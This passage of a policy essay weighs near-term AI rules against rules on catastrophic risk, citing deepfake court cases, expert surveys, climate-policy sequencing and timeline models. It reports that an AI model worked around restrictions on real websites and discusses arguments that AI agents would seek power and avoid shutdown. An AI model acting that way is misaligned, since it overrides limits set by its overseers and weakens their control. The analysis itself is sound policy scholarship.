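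AB 2839 was struck down even though it let satirists publish if they added a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Hawaii's Act 191 was also struck down in January 2026, including its disclaimer requirement (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). The act had made it a crime to recklessly spread deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, and the judge permanently barred its enforcement (Calvert, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, 2026). The 0.7 in the example looks high for a labelling rule aimed at political content.

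California's AB 2655 required social media companies to take down election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, in this case because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by lawyers for one of the challengers.

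A law can also partly survive a court challenge. A political committee in Montana sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's deepfake law, and the committee sued. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that in September 2026 the court found the law too broad but blocked its enforcement only against the committee and its treasurer. Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026) adds that the order freed them to run the ads they had planned for the general election. Montana can still enforce the law against everyone else, though others could also sue.

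Minnesota has kept its 2023 ban on election deepfakes so far. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the legislator who asked had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Elon Musk's X Corp. has brought its own challenge, which the state wants dismissed on the ground that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Neither the ruling on delay nor the state's argument settles whether the ban is constitutional.

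These defeats have not stopped states from passing more such laws. Vermont enacted a disclosure law for election deepfakes in 2026 (State and Federal Communications, 2026), even though the papers filed with the bill included a copy of the California ruling. Legislators can get credit for passing a popular law long before a court strikes it down, so outsiders can learn little about a law's chance of surviving in court from its chance of passing.

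Rules on sexual deepfakes seem safer. Nearly every state has one, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research group LawAI. A fake nude harms an identifiable person and is much further from political debate, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. xAI, also Musk's company, sued over Minnesota's nudification ban five days before it was due to take effect, and the court twice refused to suspend the ban. But the judge relied at least partly on xAI's delay in suing, so this win also leaves the constitutional question open.

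Discrimination poses a different problem because people disagree about how to measure it. LawAI cites research that found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. For example, if a larger share of one group is qualified for a job, no software can select both groups at equal rates without making mistakes. Suppose that 100 older and 100 younger people apply, and that 20 of the older applicants and 50 of the younger ones are qualified. Software that makes no mistakes picks exactly those 70 people. It treats every qualified applicant alike, but it selects younger people at two and a half times the rate of older ones. To select 35 from each group, the employer would have to reject 15 qualified younger applicants and accept 15 unqualified older ones.

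A court could also ask whether the employer's measure of "qualified" is biased, which makes the dispute harder to resolve. A regulator who tells companies to prevent discrimination therefore has to choose a definition of discrimination or let each company choose its own. Banning the software would not eliminate bias either, since the people who would make the decisions instead have their own biases.

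Other near-term harms vary just as much in tractability. LawAI suggests that privacy may be more tractable than most AI problems, because states have spent years building privacy laws that they can adapt. Psychological harm from chatbots is harder to regulate, because heavy use can look like addiction and the companies under suspicion often hold the only data that could distinguish the two.

Some rules on catastrophic risk also do well on the same tests. The state frontier laws apply to a handful of large developers, so an agency can monitor all of them, whereas no agency could monitor every employer that uses hiring software. Lawmakers can require developers to publish a safety framework or report an incident without agreement on how to measure danger. LawAI describes the California and New York laws as the beginnings of a de facto national standard.

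Requiring developers to show that a model is safe would be much harder. Skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a model's danger depends on who uses it and how. Testing for dangerous capabilities therefore has measurement problems at least as bad as those in testing for fairness.

Regulating only a few companies also carries a risk, because they can concentrate on shaping the rules. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, capture of regulators by AI companies was among the top concerns. Frontier laws could also face free speech challenges. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A developer might argue that a mandatory safety framework is such speech, though that argument is harder to make for a document about a commercial product than for a satirical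 video.

A duty to publish or report is easier to carry out than a duty to prevent a harm that nobody can measure. This is true of both hiring software and frontier models, so near-term rules are not more tractable as a class.

### How experts rate AI policies

Experts rating measures against catastrophic harm make a similar distinction between light and heavy duties. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed 24 US specialists in January and February 2025. The panel answered questions over several rounds, a process known as the Delphi method. It rated 11 categories of measures for feasibility and desirability, and found most of them uncertain on both.

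The panel judged rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards, to be the two most promising categories. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may carry out which activities were among the least promising. By the last round, the panel had grown more sceptical that most categories were feasible. It also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

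These ratings support a low number for mandatory testing in the worked example, but they don't show that it should be 0.05 rather than 0.02 or 0.15. The panel was small, and it answered more than half a year before California and New York enacted their frontier laws. Those laws fit Romanosky and colleagues' conclusion that progress might have to come from the states.

A European panel found that feasibility was also a problem for AI policies not aimed at catastrophic risk. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and other specialists in two rounds in mid-2024. The panel thought the policies it most wanted, such as giving citizens a larger part in AI governance, were less likely and less feasible. Several panellists worried more about near- and mid-term harms than about existential risk, so dislike of the agenda alone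 does not explain their doubts.

The panel agreed most clearly that the durability of European AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical detail. The EU later postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were not finished, which supports this view. Industry supplied only two of the 22 answers in the first round and one of the 19 in the second, so the survey provides little evidence about what companies would find feasible.

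### Policy windows

Ratings like these describe feasibility at one moment, but feasibility can change very quickly. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood.

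Most of the time the streams stay separate, and good proposals make no progress. A disaster or a change of government opens what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period in which advocates can attach their proposal to a problem that politicians suddenly want to solve. The window closes when attention shifts or officials feel they have done enough.

In the worked example, a 0.05 chance of enacting the testing rule could mean a steady 5 percent, or a 10 percent chance that a window opens and a 50 percent chance that the rule passes if one does. The two cases are indistinguishable until the window opens. The product for testing then rises from 0.0075 to 0.075, close to the 0.084 for labelling, and testing becomes the better choice if the harm it targets is more than 1.12 times as large as the harm labelling targets. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model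 with unusual hacking ability, arguably opened such a window in Washington.

Tractability therefore depends partly on earlier work. Before a crisis, advocates can draft a bill, test it against legal objections and have it ready to introduce. Without such a bill, the 50 percent chance might be 10 percent, or legislators might pass a hurried law that a court later strikes down. Work on a rule with almost no chance this year can therefore be worthwhile, provided that the opportunity to pass it comes before the harm is done.

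### Doubts about the size of the stakes

The break-even ratio matters only when compared with the expected size of the two harms, and philosophers dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines one of the main arguments for existential risk from AI. Proponents argue that developers will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and will find it much harder to give them the right goals than to make them look good enough to deploy. They expect some of these agents to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and to permanently disempower humanity.

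Thorstad distinguishes claims that the argument tends to conflate. Power may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, since they have several goals and weigh them against each other. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad still would not rob a bank. Even an agent that does pursue power may stop far short of taking over the world. The argument depends on the strongest claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad finds that the argument's defenders have not established this.

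One argument for expecting catastrophic misalignment is that developers will specify goals badly. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad described this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't read instructions as crudely as Russell's system does, but weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do with real tools, because in the incidents of 2026 Claude worked around restrictions on real websites. Those incidents were nowhere near an attempt to disempower anyone, so they don't undermine Thorstad's distinction between some misalignment and catastrophic misalignment.

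Alexander Turner and colleagues offer another, mathematical defence. They consider every way of shuffling the values that an agent assigns to different outcomes. Being switched off is one outcome and staying on leads to many, so at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that this count is weak evidence of how a trained agent will behave. If we swapped the values that a kind person assigns to helping an old woman across the street and to robbing her, that person would become a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have turned out that way.

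Thorstad concludes that the level of political concern about existential risk, including California's SB 1047, requires a correspondingly strong argument. But showing that an argument fails to establish a danger doesn't show that the danger is negligible, and a government may reasonably guard against something with a 1 percent chance of happening. The objection also doesn't apply to misuse, where the bad goal comes from a person, such as a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen. It doesn't rule out the smaller catastrophes that SB 53 covers, either.

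How much the objection changes the choice between rules depends on an official's initial estimate of the harms. Suppose an official thinks that expected catastrophic harm is 100 times the expected harm from deceptive content, with half of it coming from misuse and half from accidents. If Thorstad persuades the official to lower the accident estimate by 90 percent, the ratio falls to 55, and testing still comfortably beats labelling. An official who starts with a ratio of 20 and makes the same cut ends up at 11, just below the break-even point of 11.2, and should now prefer labelling.

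## The argument for starting with tractable near-term rules

Many people who favour starting with near-term rules argue that these rules also prepare a government for catastrophic risk, so even an official who cares mostly about catastrophes should begin with them. The comparison of labelling with testing left out this possible benefit because it covered only each rule's effect on the harm it targets.

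The Obama White House gave the clearest official statement of this argument. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should have "little impact on current policy". It said the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It argued that the best way to build capacity for handling the speculative risks was to address milder risks already visible, such as those to security, privacy and safety, while paying for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

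Some of the people most worried about superintelligence were pleased with this result, which did not dismiss the issue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI also quoted President Obama, who had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats and expected later generations to "see it coming" if general AI approached.

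Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Near-term harms and catastrophic risk call for largely the same policies now.
2. The regulatory capacity that a government builds by tackling present harms (staff, expertise, data, legal powers and testing facilities) carries over to catastrophic risk.
3. Early wins build coalitions and make stricter rules easier to pass and harder to reverse, a process known as a ratchet.
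4. Present harms themselves raise catastrophic risk, so reducing them reduces it.
5. There is enough time to do things in this order.

The White House officials asserted that the policies were the same and that capacity would carry over. They could be patient because they expected general AI, which would match people at all mental tasks, to be at least decades away. Other writers made the claims about ratchets and about present harms contributing to catastrophes.

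The argument doesn't need every premise to hold. If the two agendas called for identical policies, there would be no question of which to pursue first. The less they overlap, the more the argument depends on near-term rules making later ones better or easier to pass, and on having enough time for that to happen.

### Whether both agendas need the same policies

In a Lawfare essay, *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that many rules against present harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced systems. Their main example is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming can show whether a model produces toxic text, how easily people can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains. A government that screened models for present harms before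 release would also be more likely to catch a dangerous one. Liability for accidents, such as those involving self-driving cars, would encourage developers to test more carefully in general.

Tokson and colleagues think governments should work on both near-term harms and catastrophic risk, and they don't argue that near-term rules should come first. They think fear of catastrophe can bring attention and money to rules that also address discrimination and privacy. Their case is strongest for what they call systemic regulation, which covers a model from its design to its use. They accept that particular applications need their own rules, and most near-term laws that legislatures have passed are of that kind. Colorado's right to ask for a human reviewer and Minnesota's ban on fake nudes don't affect how anyone develops a frontier model.

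Several measures against catastrophic risk do almost nothing about near-term harms:

- securing model weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards
- testing whether a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon
- monitoring AI agents inside the company that is developing them, before any customer has access
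- keeping the ability to shut down a model quickly, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required

Securing a vendor's model weights does not help an older job applicant whom its software has ranked unfairly. Nor would labels on deepfakes and rules on how chatbots talk to children stop a model from helping to design a pathogen.

Some of the apparent overlap also comes only from using the same term for different tests. A red team can check for toxic text by trying the sort of requests that ordinary users make and counting the bad answers, but to check for help with weapons it needs biologists or chemists who can tell whether an answer would work. A law that requires "red teaming" without naming the risks to test for may produce only the cheaper tests for toxic text.

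The claim that the policies are the same had critics from the start. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), whose first version also dates from 2016, argues that superintelligence would create a distinctive political situation, and that certain considerations therefore deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. If this is right, a government that planned only for present harms would underweight those considerations.

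The White House officials can fairly reply that they were writing about 2016. No model then was worth stealing for use as a weapon, so research and monitoring were most of what a government could usefully do about catastrophic risk, and the officials recommended both. Ten years later governments could do much more, and the EU and California had already written some of it into law. The officials' claim that the policies were nearly identical was reasonable at the time, but it no longer describes the choice governments face.

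### Which skills carry over

The White House officials saw fairness and safety as technically related. In both cases, engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that justifies confidence in the system. A government that learned to check one might therefore be partly ready to check the other.

How far this is true depends on the work involved. The table compares an audit of hiring software for discrimination with a test of whether a frontier model would help a novice make a pathogen.

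| Part of regulatory capacity | Discrimination audit | Dangerous-capability test | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and expertise | Statisticians, employment lawyers | Biologists, security specialists, people skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities | Statistics and experimental design |
| Data | Records of who applied and who was selected | Results from unreleased models, sensitive information about weapons | Procedures for handling confidential company data |
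| Legal powers | Access to employers' and vendors' records | Access to a model before release | Only if the law covers both |
| Testing facilities | Ordinary computers | Secure computing, sometimes a laboratory | Little |

The two jobs also differ in how much a sample can show. A discrimination audit measures a pattern across many decisions, so a sample of 1,000 applicants can give a useful estimate. A dangerous-capability test looks for the worst that a model can do, and a sample is much less informative about that. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or about 3,000 harmful answers in a million attempts. Attackers also look for wording that works and share it, rather than choosing requests at random.

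The nearest historical evidence comes from environmental policy. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) looks at how early policies in California and Germany prepared the ground for stricter climate policy. California's Air Resources Board had regulated air quality for decades before it took on greenhouse gases, so it already had expert staff and a long, sometimes stormy relationship with the legislature. Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after Chernobyl, mainly to handle nuclear safety. The ministry's staff knew little about energy policy, but they learned from an early law on renewable power and used that experience to design a stronger one in 2000.

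These cases show that capacity can carry over, though the old and new jobs were fairly close, especially in California. Air pollution and greenhouse gases often come from the same chimneys and exhaust pipes, so the agency was already dealing with many of the companies that emitted greenhouse gases. Capacity built for a less similar purpose can be much less useful. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, notes that the United States had built its institutions around services, imports and consumers. This made it harder for the government to carry out the industrial policy in its 2022 climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act.

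AI looks more like the second case when the near-term harm is discrimination. An agency that audits hiring software deals with employers and software vendors, few of which train frontier models. States have also assigned discrimination and frontier models to different offices, such as Colorado's attorney general for the former and New York's Department of Financial Services for the latter. The offices that handle frontier models will not learn from those that handle discrimination unless someone arranges it.

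A defender of the 2016 argument can reply that the officials' examples were security, privacy and safety, not discrimination. Government staff who investigate AI-assisted hacking and fraud today learn how criminals use models and how safeguards fail, which is useful for preventing catastrophic misuse. This is a good reply, but it supports starting with the near-term harms from which staff learn the most relevant skills, and these may not be the harms for which rules pass most easily. For example, a ban on sexual deepfakes can pass almost unanimously, but a regulator can learn very little about frontier models from it.

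### How climate policy ratcheted up

Researchers have studied the idea that early wins lead to stricter rules much more closely in climate policy. Economists have long held that the cheapest way to cut emissions is to put a price on carbon, through a tax or by making companies buy permits to pollute, but most governments started with other policies. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner describe how California and the EU first supported clean technologies, which made later emission cuts cheaper and created businesses that stood to gain from further cuts. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* explains that political scientist Nina Kelsey named this process the "green spiral", in which a growing clean energy industry supports more ambitious policy, and that policy makes the industry grow further.

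Pahle and colleagues define a ratcheting-up sequence as one in which an early policy changes conditions enough to overcome a barrier to a stricter policy. They identify four kinds of barrier.

| Barrier | How early policy lowered it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | Support for new technology gave manufacturers and installers practice | The median US price of large solar plants fell almost 60 percent between 2007–09 and 2015, and California raised its renewable electricity target from 20 to 33 and then 50 percent |
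| Opposition from established interests | Payments created companies and investors who wanted the policy to continue | Green businesses helped defend California's climate rules against a ballot initiative in 2010 |
| Weak institutions | An existing agency took on the new problem | California's Air Resources Board moved from air quality into climate |
| Free riding, where other places benefit without acting | Laws let other places copy the stricter rule | Other US states could adopt California's vehicle standards, and federal standards repeatedly tightened afterwards |

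To show that an early rule worked as a ratchet and was not merely followed by a stricter one, Pahle and colleagues ask for evidence that a barrier existed, an account of how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and a stricter policy that resulted. They admit that the causal links are hard to prove even in their own cases. By this test, China's algorithm registry comes closer to a ratchet than California's deepfake laws do, though it has not yet led to binding rules on catastrophic risk.

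The pattern extends beyond two places. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of sequences towards carbon pricing. An earlier version, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), looked at countries that had eventually adopted a national carbon price and found that all of them did so late. Because that sample excludes countries that passed the easy policies and then stopped, it is limited evidence of how likely easy policies are to lead to a carbon price. The excluded cases matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a ratchet.

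### When sequences stalled

*Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) followed two EU policies through two decades of reform and found that only one ratcheted up fairly clearly. It drew on documents and interviews with 19 experts, more than half of them German.

The success was the EU's emissions trading system, which started in 2005 as a weak scheme. Each country set its own cap on emissions, and governments gave companies nearly all their permits for free. The resulting low permit prices helped reformers by showing that the system was affordable but not doing enough. Free permits also kept industry from fighting the whole system, because lobbyists concentrated on getting more of them. National governments grew tired of bargaining with their own companies and accepted a single EU cap in the 2009 reform. After another reform in 2018, permit prices rose to about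 €20–30.

The renewable energy directive was less successful. The EU set a binding target for each country in 2009, then dropped these national targets in 2018 even as it raised the target for the EU as a whole. Part of the reason was a backlash against costs. Governments in Spain, the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria had promised generous subsidies and did not lower them as fast as solar panels got cheaper, so investors made very high profits at the expense of electricity customers. The governments then slashed the subsidies, in some cases for projects already built, and many jobs in the industry disappeared.

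The supporters of the two policies did not work together for most of this period either. Renewable energy groups had seen emissions trading as a threat to their subsidies, and seven interviewees described a strong rivalry. Renewables policy did eventually help carbon pricing, but mostly because it made clean power cheaper and officials learned from it what worked.

In the United States, the sequence may have stopped after its easy first stage. Clark's *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition* quotes the political scientist David Victor saying that the country is removing its rewards for clean energy and is unlikely to introduce penalties for large emitters. Victor also co-wrote *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which used a computer model of the US economy to compare different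 orders of policy. In the model, starting with subsidies made progress but did not reduce the penalties needed later, which are politically harder to introduce. According to Scimex's *'Carrots' can't save the climate*, a carbon price introduced in 2035 or 2045 had to be at least as high as one used from the start without subsidies.

Near-term AI rules mostly lack the features that made the climate ratchet work. Solar subsidies gave money to companies that then lobbied for more, whereas a ban on fake nudes creates no industry that would profit from a stricter frontier law. Such a ban also doesn't make it cheaper to secure model weights. Firms that audit hiring software might be an exception, since they would gain from wider auditing requirements, but they would have no particular reason to want AI models tested for biological weapons risks.

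The climate evidence gives more support to starting with a weak rule on catastrophic risk than to starting with rules on near-term harms. In the emissions trading case, a single policy grew stricter as officials learned from a weak first version, and it applied to the same companies and the same harm throughout. California's SB 53 resembles that first version much more than any deepfake law does. It imposes light duties on the developers that a stricter frontier law would cover, and it requires the state to reassess its definition of a frontier model every year.

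### How a weak first rule can block a stronger one

Lock-in, the opposite of a ratchet, occurs when an early rule makes a better one harder to adopt. Pahle and colleagues give two examples from energy policy. Regulators often exempt older power plants from new pollution standards to get the standards passed, and the exemptions then prove hard to remove. A coalition that helps advance policy at one stage can also obstruct it later. In Germany, there are signs that the renewable energy companies that subsidies helped create have opposed a move to stricter carbon pricing, because it would replace the subsidies they depend on.

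A weak first rule can also reduce demand for a stronger one. John Kingdon observed that a policy window closes when officials feel they have done enough. Legislators who have passed a transparency law for frontier models can tell worried voters they have dealt with the problem, and companies can say the new law needs time to work. These responses can delay further legislation even if nobody argues that the first law is sufficient.

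New York is the closest AI example. To satisfy Governor Hochul, legislators there replaced their ban on unreasonably risky models with text modelled on SB 53, California's weaker law. Without SB 53, New York would have had no ready-made alternative, but it might also have had no frontier law at all, since Hochul objected to the original bill itself and could have vetoed it. An early rule can thus become a template for later ones, which can weaken a strict bill or help a weak one pass.

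Tokson and colleagues see early laws as useful partly because lawmakers can amend them to cover new threats instead of starting from nothing. But amendments can also weaken a law. Colorado and the EU both started with ambitious near-term duties and then retreated from them, while the emissions trading system started with modest duties and grew. Two AI laws are too few to prove that modest beginnings work better, but they show that passing an initial law doesn't guarantee a stricter one later.

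The worked example can show how much it matters whether an early law helps or hinders a later one. A labelling law, once enacted, averts 14 percent of the harm from deceptive content on average (0.7 × 0.2). Suppose the government then tries to pass the testing rule, which has a 5 percent chance. The table assumes that the labelling law either raises this chance to 10 percent (a ratchet) or lowers it to 2 percent (lock-in). Totals are percentages of the harm from deceptive content.

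| Expected catastrophic harm, relative to harm from deceptive content | No effect on testing | Ratchet | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 14 | 29 | 5 |
| 100 times | 14 | 89 | −31 |

In the last row, the testing rule's chance of enactment falls by 3 percentage points because of lock-in. Once enacted, the rule averts 15 percent of catastrophic harm on average (0.5 × 0.3), so the loss is 0.45 percent of catastrophic harm. With catastrophic harm 100 times as large, this equals 45 percent of the harm from deceptive content, far more than the 14 percent that labelling averts. The probabilities are invented, but in general, the more weight someone gives to catastrophic risk, the more the case for a near-term rule depends on its side effects and the less on the harm it directly prevents.

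Legislators can reduce the danger of lock-in when they write the first rule. The EU built regular reviews into emissions trading and later made power companies buy permits they had once received free, so even valuable exemptions can sometimes be reversed. Pahle and colleagues also suggest expiry dates for policies that should be temporary. A frontier law could set a date on which its transparency duties lapse unless the legislature renews or strengthens them, although a hostile legislature could let them expire.

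### Whether present harms raise catastrophic risk

The remaining argument for near-term rules is that they reduce catastrophic risk directly, without depending on later rules. On the accumulative view that Kasirzadeh described, ordinary AI harms can weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, explain how this might happen without assuming major advances in AI. They use "risk factor" to mean something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one, even if it would not be a catastrophe by itself.

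They identify seven kinds of causal connection. An arms race over AI could tempt countries or companies to cut corners on safety, and tension between great powers could lead to nuclear or biological war. Malicious users could design pathogens or spread disinformation. Surveillance could help a repressive regime last indefinitely, and corporate lobbying could weaken governments. Training large models adds to carbon emissions. The systems that choose what people see on social media could leave the public too divided and misinformed to respond well to a pandemic or to climate change.

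The evidence for these chains is weaker for the later links. In the social media case, recommendation systems would have to increase polarisation or false beliefs, these would have to damage the response to an emergency, and that damage would have to turn a survivable emergency into an existential one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the false claims about vaccines that spread online during the COVID-19 pandemic. This example makes the early steps plausible but gives little support to the last one. A chain of four links, each with an independent 50 percent chance of holding, would hold about 6 percent of the time.

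Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the idea as a hypothesis, attach no probabilities, and call comparisons drawn from their map "speculative at best". They also leave out most of the ways in which AI could reduce existential risk, so their map cannot show whether current AI makes the world more dangerous overall. Many weak chains could still add up to a substantial risk, and the paper makes a reasonable case for studying them.

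Even if all the chains were strong, they would support only some near-term rules. Hiring discrimination is not among the seven connections. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively consider tension between states the most important factor, and it affects five of their six sources of existential risk. Hiring audits and chatbot laws do little to reduce that tension. Disinformation fits the argument better, because governments already try to regulate it as a near-term harm. But American courts have been striking down laws on election deepfakes, which makes disinformation one of the least tractable near-term harms, even though it has one of the more plausible links to catastrophe.

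A supporter of near-term rules could answer that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth a great deal, because so much is at stake. That reasoning also supports rules aimed directly at catastrophic risk, which need fewer steps to go as planned. For example, keeping a dangerous model's weights out of a terrorist group's hands would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic without requiring politics to become less polarised first.

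## The argument against waiting: lead times and irreversible harm

The case for starting with near-term rules also assumes there is enough time to add rules on catastrophic risk later. The near-term rules might prepare a government well for that risk, but the preparation is worth little if a catastrophe comes before the later rules take effect.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Refineries and engine designers had spent decades adapting to it before governments tried to remove it.

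AI has some unusually severe versions of this problem. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later rule can recall the copies. But the dilemma is also a reason to avoid hasty rules, because an official who acts before the harm is clear may regulate the wrong thing. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

### Which work belongs early

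The philosopher Toby Ord asked in his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour of work against existential risks does the most good. He identified five effects, which the last column of the table applies to AI rules.

| Effect | Ord's reasoning | Favours | Example in AI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Distant threats are hard to see clearly, so early work may address the wrong one | Waiting | A law written around the wrong kind of model |
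| Course setting | The sooner people correct a wrong direction, the more they gain | Acting early | Deciding which agency should be responsible for frontier models |
| Self-improvement | Skills and influence pay off for longer if people acquire them sooner | Acting early | Training government staff to test models |
| Growth | Early work can recruit people and money for later | Acting early | Building a field of independent evaluators |
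| Serial depth | Some stages can't start until earlier ones finish | Acting early | Agreeing on a test before requiring companies to pass it |

Ord thought it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much early on as later. He was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that such work needed a head start of only a couple of years.

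On this reasoning, a government should begin with resources it can use against many dangers, such as trained staff, and leave detailed rules until later. The White House recommended something close to this in 2016. However, Ord was planning for a long wait. In a survey of experts at the time, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the field's leading researchers. If the danger is only a few years away, it is easier to see and early investments have less time to grow. The same five effects then favour more work on specific rules.

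### What a delay costs

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much it matters when a rule takes effect. Suppose that a catastrophe arrives at a constant yearly rate, with an even chance that it happens within *m* years. A rule can help only if it takes effect before the catastrophe. The chance that the catastrophe still hasn't happened after *t* years is 2^(−t/m), which is one quarter after 2*m* years.

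Let *L* be the rule's lead time, the number of years between starting work on it and its taking effect. A government can start on the rule now or do near-term rules first, which delays it by *d* years. If the prompt rule averts a share *p* of the harm still to come, and the delayed rule a share *q*, the expected shares of all catastrophic harm averted are:

- prompt rule: p × 2^(−L/m)
- delayed rule: q × 2^(−(L + d)/m)

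The two rules do equally well when these amounts are equal. Dividing both sides by p × 2^(−(L + d)/m) removes *L* and leaves:

q ÷ p = 2^(d/m)

This is how many times as effective the delayed rule must be to break even.

| Median time until the danger arrives | Two-year delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 6 years | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| 30 years | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The half-year column covers the case in which experience with near-term rules speeds up work on the later rule and recovers most of the lost time. The 30-year row is close to what Ord expected in 2014 and to the view of the White House officials who thought general AI was at least decades away. At that distance, a two-year delay is worthwhile if the later rule is as little as 5 percent better, so their patience was reasonable.

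If the median time to catastrophe is two years, the later rule has to be twice as effective as the prompt one to make up for the delay. That is impossible if the prompt rule would have averted more than half the harm, since the later rule would have to avert more than all of it. Lead time does not change this ratio, but it does affect how much harm either rule can avert. If the lead time is also two years, there is a 50% chance that the catastrophe comes before either rule takes effect.

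Nobody knows the median. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that the evidence is too thin for anyone to be confident of a date and that people should plan for the whole range. In the model, this uncertainty makes delay worse than a single average date would suggest. Suppose the median is equally likely to be 2 years or 20. The chance of getting through a two-year delay is 50 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second. The average is 72 percent, so the delayed rule must be 1.40 times as effective. Using the average median of 11 years would give only 1.13.

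The model assumes that danger arrives at a constant rate, which may be wrong. If AI can't cause a catastrophe for the next three years, and a prompt rule would take effect in one, a two-year delay loses no protection against catastrophe. The model also leaves out the harm that near-term rules prevent during the delay, and the chance that a political opportunity to pass the later rule will arise and then end. If the danger might never arrive, the ratio stays the same, because the value of both rules falls by the same proportion, but the case for spending the effort on near-term harms is stronger.

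The model's biggest omission is catastrophes that society survives. It treats a rule as useless once a catastrophe has happened, which is true of human extinction but not of an incident that just meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After such an incident, a government can still try to prevent the next one. If these incidents recur at a steady rate over 20 years, a two-year delay cuts protection from 20 years to 18, ignoring lead time. The later rule then needs to be 1.11 times as effective, however frequent the incidents are. Delay matters so much in the first row of the table because the model assumes the harm is irreversible.

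### How fast AI is advancing

The most widely used measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year.

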